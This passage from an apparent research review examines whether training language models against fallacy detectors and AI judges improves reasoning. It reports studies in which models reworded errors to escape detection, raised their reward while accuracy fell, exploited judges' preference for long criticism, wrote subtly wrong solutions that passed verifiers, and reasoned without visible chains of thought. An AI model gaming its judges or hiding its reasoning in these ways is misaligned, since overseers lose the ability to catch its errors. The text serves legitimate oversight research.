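On topics like those in training, the whole improvement came from a drop in faulty generalisation, the most common fallacy in the training pairs and the one with the largest penalty. Other fallacies became slightly more common, though possibly by chance. On topics from another source, faulty generalisation didn't fall at all, and the improvement came from drops in other fallacies. The model seems to have learned something useful, but not how to consistently avoid the fallacy it had trained on most.

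People also preferred the trained Llama 2 model's arguments to the baseline's, choosing them in 46 percent of comparisons and the baseline's in 23 percent. The evidence for GPT-4's fallacy counts is weaker than it looks. The majority of annotators agreed with GPT-4 in 95.5 percent of cases, but they saw its verdict first and only had to say whether they agreed.

Much of this gain may also be possible without training. When Mouchel and colleagues gave Llama 2 definitions and examples of fallacies and told it to avoid them, its fallacy rate on 100 topics fell from 55 to 21 percent with no further training.

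### Fewer flags without fewer errors

A model rewarded for avoiding flags gets the same reward whether it corrects a mistake or only rewords it to escape detection. Suppose a model writes 100 flawed arguments and a detector flags 80 of them. If training leads the model to reword 60 of those so that the detector misses them, the detector will flag only 20, even though all 100 are still flawed. A judge who relies on the detector will then be worse off.

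Technical errors make this more likely. A model would lose no reward for falsely claiming that every bounded sequence converges, because no fallacy label fits that error, but it could lose some for citing a qualified expert if the detector mistook the citation for a fallacious appeal to authority.

Whether fallacy training has this effect is conjecture. Mouchel and colleagues never rewarded their models for satisfying GPT-4, and they didn't check the arguments for factual errors. A proper test would have subject experts count those errors before and after training.

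Researchers have measured the same effect with other automated judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker Gemini model accepted its answer. As training went on, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Their judge looked for wrong answers in general, and a detector limited to a list of fallacies would probably be easier to get past.

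### Training with an opponent

An opponent that also learns during training may keep a model from exploiting its judge. Elasky and colleagues found gains from criticism without any training, so those gains don't show whether training with such an opponent works.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model by having it debate copies of itself about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved. Training a "consultant", a model that argues without an opponent, to persuade the same judge produced no such gain. The debaters learned to quote the story nearly twice as much, while the consultant mostly repeated its own quotations.

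Arnesen and colleagues conclude that hearing evidence for both sides contributed more to the gain than refutation, the part of a debate that most resembles fallacy detection. The judge reached 77 percent accuracy with debates and 75 percent when it read arguments from two consultants who never saw each other's. Debates with only one speech per side, which left no room for rebuttal, worked as well as longer ones.

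Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to make solutions easier to check. They trained a small verifier to tell correct solutions to school mathematics problems from incorrect ones. They then trained a larger model in two roles, one writing correct solutions that the verifier would accept and the other writing incorrect solutions that it would accept. They trained the verifier further on both kinds of solution and repeated the cycle.

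Over the rounds, people with 45 seconds per solution became better and faster at judging the helpful solutions, but worse at judging the deliberately wrong ones, whose mistakes grew fewer and subtler. In one published example, the solution made a technical error in otherwise normal working by turning the problem's words into the wrong equation. This result is the closest measured parallel to the worry about fallacy training. But the training deliberately rewarded the model for being wrong, unlike ordinary training, and Kirchner and colleagues say their trial with the wrong solutions had design flaws.

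Training the model to write solutions that were easier to check also made it less accurate. The helpful model solved about 60 percent of the problems, compared with about 80 percent for a model trained only to get the right answer. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss by training one model to solve the problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easier to check. The pair solved 56.9 percent of their test problems, almost the same as the solver alone, while their version of the original method solved 22.3 percent. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to judge.

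Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their experiment. They trained the same Gemini model as both solver and critic, rewarding it as the solver when the judge accepted an answer and as the critic when the judge rejected it.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge who also reads a critic | 74.7% | Holds steady |
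| The correct answers | 77.3% | Holds steady |

The critic closed 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers, which is only about two percentage points. The steadiness matters more because, without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training then.

When the critic could write as much as it liked, it soon won almost every time because the judge favoured long criticisms, so the researchers limited it to 150 words or fewer. Even with this limit, the critic conceded often early in training but rarely later, although they had instructed it to confirm correct solutions. Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in which the solver's mathematics improved but the critic learned to exploit the judge. They used easier problems, most of which the model could solve before training, so the two results aren't directly comparable.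 Carro and colleagues regard exploitation of the judge as an open problem for debate training.

Kenton and colleagues also had the solver write its solution in short numbered steps, with no critic. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly, although argument mining should work best on text in this format. They suspect the format took up capacity the model needed for the mathematics. A rebuttal from the solver made no difference with the normal judge but helped a deliberately weakened one.

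These experiments are good evidence that training with an opponent can keep a judge useful for longer, but they cover only reading comprehension and mathematics, where the researchers knew the right answers. Extending the result to medicine or law is conjecture, and so is the idea that a critic limited to naming fallacies would have the same effect.

### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

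A text-based tool can examine only what a model writes, which may not reflect how it reached its answer. Barnes and Christiano point out that this can happen without dishonesty. An expert may rely on intuition built up over many cases, then have to construct a different, longer argument for a layperson. Kim and Lee's method deliberately separates finding the answer from explaining it, using a different model for each.

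*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of general text.

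How much it matters that a model leaves out part of its reasoning depends on the task. If a model writes a complete proof and every step is valid, the theorem is true however the model found it. A treatment recommendation usually can't be proved like this, so a doctor has to trust some of the judgement behind it. If the model didn't write down the consideration that decided its recommendation, an argument map will omit it and a fallacy detector can't check it.
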